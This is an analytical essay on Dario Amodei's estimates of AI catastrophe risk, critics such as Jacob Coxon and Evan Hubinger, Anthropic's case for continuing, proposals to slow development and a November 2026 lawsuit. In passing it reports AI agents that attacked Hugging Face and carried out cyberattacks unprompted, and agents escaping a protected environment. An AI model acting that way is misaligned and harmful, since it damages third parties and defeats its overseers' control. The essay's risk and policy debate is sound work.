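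Liron Shapira's guest on *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, was Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. They point out that Amodei thinks AI capable of dominating the world militarily could arrive within one or two years, and that he more or less concedes that nobody knows how to control it reliably. Shapira says a reader still wouldn't guess that Amodei saw a significant chance of everyone dying, and he calls this "the missing mood".

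In his defence, Amodei points to a backlash that he blames on sensational warnings in 2023 and 2024. Mowshowitz blames it instead on a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests, and on people deciding that the danger was overblown because nothing terrible had happened yet. Stewart thinks Amodei adds to the backlash by calling worried people quasi-religious. Neither side offers much evidence, and Amodei presents his account as an impression. Stewart gives Amodei credit for the essay's broad message that AI is very high-stakes and could end very badly.

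The criticism that Amodei plays down the odds fits the essay better than the estimate, since the 25% he gave on stage in 2025 is hardly low. Mowshowitz and Shapira want him to say plainly how likely he thinks it is that everyone dies.

Other people's estimates give some idea of whether his number is low, though they cover different events:

| Who | When | Event | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | October 2023 | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization, no deadline | 10–25% |
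| AI researchers, in a survey | October 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment within 100 years | Mean 14.4%, median 5% |
| Christiano | April 2023 | AI takeover | 22% |
| Ben Mann, Anthropic co-founder | July 2025 | An existential or extremely bad outcome | 0–10% |
| Stewart | Early 2026 | Superintelligent AI killing everyone | 60–90% |

The survey of 2,778 researchers took place in the same month as Amodei's podcast interview. The mean is nearly three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. In *The Fault Beneath Silicon Valley*, elmerdata points out that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Amodei's range is above the median and includes the mean. But he was also counting disasters that humanity could recover from, so he could agree with the median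 researcher about extinction and disempowerment and still give a higher total.

The surveys also partly support Gold. Fortune (2026) reports that in the 2022 edition, the typical respondent put the chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, but at 10% when the question specified that humans had lost control of AI. The second figure should be no larger than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. If the wording can double the answers of people who build these systems, a gap between 5% and 10% means very little.

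Mann gave an estimate on Lenny's Podcast that overlaps with Amodei's only at 10%. This is some evidence against a coordinated company message, since two founders running a fear campaign would probably have agreed on a number. But the estimates may differ only because the two men had different events in mind. Amodei explicitly included misuse and conflict, while Mann gave no such list.

Christiano's breakdown is the closest comparison. His 22% chance of a takeover and 9% chance that most humans die without one add up to 31% for events that Amodei would presumably count as catastrophes. That is above the top of Amodei's range, even though it leaves out smaller disasters that he would also count. Amodei is somewhat more optimistic than Christiano and much more optimistic than Stewart, but he was probably more worried than most AI researchers in 2023.

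## Is the estimate consistent with building frontier models?

Someone can believe that Amodei is sincere and that his estimate is about right, and still object to what Anthropic does. The company builds frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and he expects the danger to come from models like these. The objection goes like this:

1. Nobody may impose a 10–25% risk of catastrophe on people who haven't consented to it.
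2. Amodei believes the risk from AI is that high.
3. Anthropic imposes this risk on people by building frontier models.
4. Therefore, Anthropic should stop.

Amodei can build frontier models and believe they might lead to catastrophe without contradicting himself, just as a smoker can believe that cigarettes cause cancer. The charge is that Anthropic is acting wrongly if his estimate is right. The easiest objection to this charge is that the 10–25% covers AI from every company and country, and Anthropic contributes only part of that risk. Amodei goes further and argues that Anthropic reduces the total risk.

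### Critics outside and inside the company

In October 2023, ControlAI made the narrower complaint to IBTimes UK that the firms with these fears were "calling the shots" on regulation. Someone could agree with that and still let Anthropic build models, as long as other people wrote the rules. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, expected governments at the Bletchley Park summit to agree on rules that would let companies keep developing "god-like" AI almost unchecked.

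In September 2026, Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe. Hardly anyone would accept those odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The comparison is too kind to AI companies in one respect, because passengers can get off a plane but people can't opt out of the risk from AI. It is also too harsh, because Boeing could remove the danger by cancelling the aircraft, whereas Anthropic's rivals would probably carry on if it stopped.

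Axios was reacting to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. Coxon, 27, had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In a seven-post thread, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and accused them of "gambling with our lives". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post, reports that the thread had 169 million views by 13 September. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes Coxon as saying that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives tone this down in the press.

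Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon in a reply and put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems whose output people struggle to check, added that more senior employees are generally more worried.

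Hubinger's estimate covers only extinction, which would leave nobody to learn from the mistake, so it makes the charge against Anthropic harder to answer than Amodei's broader estimate does. Yet Hubinger wrote this as an Anthropic employee. He and Coxon agree about the danger but drew opposite conclusions about whether to work there.

Amodei largely agreed with Coxon too, saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," and then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. The two men seem to agree about how dangerous AI is, but they disagree about what would happen to the risk if Anthropic stopped. That is a factual disagreement, although paddo concludes that they never disagreed about the facts.

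### Amodei's reasons for continuing

Amodei has given three main reasons. The first is the benefits that people would lose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay he published four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He mentions that he survived an early-stage cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago.

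His second reason is that somebody else would build the technology. He recently told CNN that if Anthropic went too slowly, the wrong people would end up in control of AI, which would also make disaster much more likely. The remark appears in 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese article based on Business Insider reporting. Anthropic has similarly said that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing public deliberation, a statement quoted in Downes's (2026) commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

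The third reason is Anthropic's influence on other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei describes how the "race to the top" works in recruitment. When a candidate accepts a job because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He writes that this influence could make AI less dangerous overall than it would be without Anthropic.

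This last claim is the counterfactual argument, which judges a company by how the risk would differ if it didn't take part. Amodei acknowledges the main difficulty with it, which is that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the whole field.

### The risk with and without Anthropic

Amodei's published estimate gives the chance of catastrophe with Anthropic at the frontier, but not what the chance would be without it. He could therefore be right about the risk and wrong about whether his company reduces it. If the chance is 25% with Anthropic and would be 27% without it, Anthropic prevents a catastrophe in two of every hundred possible futures, and quitting would be a mistake if nothing else mattered. If the chance would be only 22% without it, Anthropic causes a catastrophe in three of every hundred.

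Amodei also doesn't need a precise estimate of the risk to be right about Anthropic's effect on it. A driver who doesn't know whether the chance of a crash is 1% or 2% can still be sure that good brakes reduce it. But the evidence about Anthropic is much less clear. If the only possibilities were the two above, lowering the risk by two percentage points or raising it by three, Amodei would have to be more than 60% confident in the first for taking part to lower the risk on average.

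Examples of rivals copying Anthropic's safety practices aren't enough to show a gain. Suppose the risk without Anthropic is 22%, its influence on other companies cuts that by a tenth, and the extra competition raises it by 26%:

22% × 0.90 × 1.26 ≈ 25%

In this example, Anthropic would have made the world more dangerous even if everything Amodei says about the race to the top were true.

In a question-and-answer session on X a week after resigning, Coxon said Anthropic had largely started the latest race towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. According to 凤凰网, he said Anthropic was pushing so hard that OpenAI had to drop side projects such as Sora, its video generator. He added that Anthropic's leaders had done this because they believed the race was inevitable, so if he is right, their belief helped to cause it.

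Amodei's defence and Coxon's accusation may both be correct, because they concern different decisions. Perhaps the risk would be 22% if Anthropic had never existed, but would rise to 27% if it quit now that the race is under way, because less careful companies would take its customers and staff. Anthropic would then have been wrong to enter the race, but would also be wrong to quit while the others continued. This defence is uncomfortable for Anthropic because it would rely on a danger the company had helped to create.

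Any other company can use the same argument. Suppose five companies lead the field, and each correctly believes that quitting alone would raise the risk from 25% to 27%. Each has a good reason to stay, even though the risk might fall to 5% if all five quit together. In that situation, being better than its replacement isn't a complete defence for Anthropic, and its efforts to bring about a joint halt or slowdown matter more. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the related point in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best of the available alternatives and still not be good enough.

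### Could everyone slow down?

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei called stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He thought the method for building powerful AI was so simple that someone would inevitably use it. He argued that if democratic countries agreed to stop, authoritarian ones would carry on because of AI's economic and military value, and nobody could enforce a deal against them.

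Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, and the AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt objected to the essay. Mowshowitz sided with them, complaining that Amodei in effect endorses racing on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless. A joint slowdown would be unprecedented, but the AI Amodei expects would be too. He tells people who think misalignment is inevitable that neat theories about new things often turn out to be wrong, and the same caution should apply to his prediction that countries can't cooperate.

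Enforcement might also be easier than he suggests, because training a frontier model takes a great many chips, usually in large data centres that are hard to hide. A treaty could limit the chips even if it couldn't stop people from thinking of better algorithms. Suppose that the computing power used for training grows 4.5-fold a year and that better algorithms make it three times as effective each year. Together they multiply effective computing power by 13.5 a year. If a treaty froze the hardware, five years of progress would take almost twelve:

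5 × ln(13.5) / ln(3) ≈ 11.8 years

That would be a large gain, but it would shrink if AI sped up research on algorithms. If algorithms improved ninefold a year, the same treaty would stretch five years to less than eight and a half. Developers might also spread their training over many smaller sites to avoid inspection.

By September, Amodei was calling for a slowdown himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he explains that he changed his position partly because AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, as AI increasingly helped to build its successors. His other reason was that in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The next day,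 CBS News broadcast an interview in which he said that for too long "the industry lied" about AI risks and that companies needed to slow down.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He says pacing doesn't mean halting training, and in the November essay he still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". But a plan to slow the whole industry is hard to reconcile with his view in January that even a substantial slowdown was untenable.

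The response suggests he had been too pessimistic, at least about American companies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman supported a voluntary slowdown and that more than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government for regulation. By November, the White House had arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Sharing reports is much easier than agreeing to limits, though. Coxon complained that Anthropic's leaders were too wary of both governments to believe negotiations could work.

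Amodei doesn't regret opposing a pause in 2023, when an open letter called for one. He argues that models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment during a pause would have been like researching human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about research, but legislators could have used the time too. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, Amodei worries that early government action is at least a year behind the technology, but he argues that laws written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the most important risks.

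Amodei now thinks that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger. Whether that justifies delaying AI's benefits depends partly on what "catastrophe" means. Suppose AI would prevent 10 million of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, so a one-year delay would mean 10 million more deaths. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, even ignoring future generations, which easily justifies the delay. But if the catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, the same reduction would save only 8 million lives, slightly fewer than the delay would lose. Amodei's estimate includes both kinds of disaster without separating them.

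### Consent and who decides

Even if Anthropic lowers the risk, the people exposed to that risk haven't agreed to the company's work. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would improve the patient's chance of survival. Coxon seems to have been making a similar point when he criticized Anthropic's leaders for a "consequentialist" philosophy, one that judges actions only by their results. He wrote that if the race is inevitable, you shouldn't take part in it.

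The surgeon comparison isn't perfect. A patient can avoid the risks of surgery by refusing it, but if the public refused one company's AI, it would still face the risk from other companies' AI, which it hasn't consented to either. No company could ask eight billion people individually for consent. Laws and elections are the nearest practical substitute, and in most countries they have barely addressed frontier AI. If the industry lied about the risks, as Amodei told CBS, people couldn't have given informed consent anyway.

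Amodei accepts much of this objection. He told 60 Minutes in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*). In the June essay, he wrote that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI. He wanted the United States to regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft. Independent testers would check the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other risks worse. The government could then block a model's release.

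This partly answers ControlAI, since Amodei was asking the government to take a power away from companies like his. But a regulator that acts only at release would be too late to prevent some of the dangers he describes. OpenAI's agents, for example, escaped from a supposedly protected environment inside the company. Amodei's later proposals come closer to addressing this, because the embedded evaluators would also examine how companies train their models. In November he also proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

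Critics doubt that Anthropic should have so much influence over the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down. He objects to letting the industry police itself, even if Amodei's fears are genuine. Mowshowitz thought a leaked draft of Anthropic's proposed AI bill wasn't clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

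Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition is very hard to meet, because someone could put the chance of catastrophe at 60% and still think safe AI was possible. He has never given a probability at which Anthropic would stop, though he told Bloomberg in June that 25% was too high.

### The November 2026 lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The groups argue that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products as inevitable, which directly challenges the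 claim that someone else would build the technology anyway.

The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the executives' warnings as evidence. Its eighth paragraph cites Amodei's 2025 answer of about 25% for AI going "really, really badly", rather than his 2023 range. It adds that this threat includes a large-scale biological attack, but the source for that is a news report from July 2023, more than two years before he gave the 25%. Combining the two is probably fair, since he explicitly counted misuse in October 2023. The complaint is less well supported when it says the defendants assign "intolerably high odds" to devastation that includes the death of every human being. That describes Hubinger's estimate much better than Amodei's, which has no separate figure for extinction.

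The 25% estimate is useful evidence that Anthropic's chief executive considered the danger serious while his company kept building models. It doesn't show how much of the danger Anthropic causes, or that developing a model is an unfair business practice under California law. The plaintiffs therefore also rely on harm that has already happened, including cyberattacks by AI agents that nobody had told to attack.

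The plaintiffs are suing five companies at once, so Anthropic can't simply answer that Google or OpenAI would take its place. An injunction against all five would be close to the joint halt in the example above, but only among American companies. It wouldn't bind developers in China, and Amodei's case against stopping depends mainly on what Chinese developers would do.
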